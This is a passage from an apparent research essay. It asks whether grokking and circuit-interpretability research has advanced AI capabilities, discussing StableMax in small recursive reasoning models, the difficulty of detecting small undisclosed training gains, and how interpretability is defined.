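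The gain is also narrow. The 64-fold figure comes from models trained on arithmetic, and a language model that can run a program gets exact sums without better number embeddings. These embeddings could still help with text full of numbers, such as financial tables, but the addition experiments did not test that. They do show that understanding a model's representation can lead to a better one for the same kind of task. This is roughly what Hobbhahn and others had worried about, though on a very small scale.

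### StableMax in recursive reasoning models

Researchers have also used StableMax, the slower-growing replacement for the exponential in the softmax, outside grokking experiments. Guan Wang and colleagues used it in the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), a network with 27 million weights that solves Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then used it in a simpler network with 7 million weights, described in *Less is More* (2025). Both networks apply the same few layers repeatedly to improve an answer. The smaller one scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than many much larger language models at the time.

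These networks are much closer to grokking experiments than to language-model pretraining. On Sudoku, for example, they train for a very long time on about a thousand puzzles and altered copies of them. A network trained this way can fit its training set and keep enlarging its logits. Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors stop learning in this condition, so StableMax is a sensible choice.

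How much StableMax helps is unknown. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations test the repeated use of layers, the number of layers and a running average of the weights, among other things, but they do not compare StableMax with the ordinary softmax. Without that comparison, none of the 45% can be credited to StableMax. Running it would take little compute because the networks are tiny, and it could show that StableMax helps or hurts, since accuracy on ImageNet was lower with StableMax.

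StableMax came from work on rounding errors, so a clear benefit from it would show that the wider study of grokking, rather than the circuit analyses, had produced a useful training method for small datasets.

### What the absence of a measured gain can mean

Companies that train the largest models keep most of their methods private, so one could be using gradient filtering or an idea from a circuit paper without anyone outside knowing. *Total research transparency would be nice* proposes letting everyone see training code, scaling curves and architecture designs, which today usually only a company's own researchers can see.

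Large gains are easier to detect from the public record than small ones. Moonlight's developers, for example, published their results with Muon soon after its introduction. If another method from the grokking literature halved the cost of pretraining, some developer of open models would probably have found and reported it too. A 2% saving would be worth $2 million on a $100 million training run, but it could easily stay hidden because outsiders could not separate it from the effects of better data or tuning. Even in open experiments, Wen and colleagues found that poor tuning could make a small gain look large.

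The commenter who claimed almost no effect on capabilities suggested measuring a model's general abilities and the relevant safety property before and after a change. This is a straightforward test for a specific method, such as a new loss function or optimizer, but it does not work for an idea that changes what people think is worth trying, because there is no version of the field without the idea to compare with.

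Research on grokking may have made people more willing to train on repeated data with strong weight decay, as Kim and colleagues later did with language models. But regularization is a much older remedy for overfitting, and their result can be explained without grokking. Surveying the researchers might show what influenced them, although memories and acknowledgments are both imperfect records.

Recruitment is just as hard to measure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has at least five authors who had worked on grokking: Bilal Chughtai, Neel Nanda, Stella Biderman, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark. Their presence doesn't show whether grokking drew anyone into the field or was simply a convenient topic for people who were already interested. Other authors work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build leading models. Researchers can bring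 ideas to such companies without publishing them, so the circuit analyses could have had some influence on capabilities that no paper records.

The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that studies of attention have led to "numerous fundamental improvements", citing work on unusually large values inside models and on tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It counts these informal investigations as interpretability, even though they do not reverse-engineer a complete algorithm. Under that definition, it is much harder to argue that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities. But these studies examined problems in working language models, where a diagnosis can directly suggest a fix, whereas the grokking analyses explained a small network that already gave the right answers.

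The circuit analyses could also indirectly slow capabilities research by drawing people away from it. For example, someone might see a striking result on modular addition and decide to study circuits instead of building larger models. One commenter on the H3 case study considers such moves good for safety, even if the person's new work sometimes helps capabilities.
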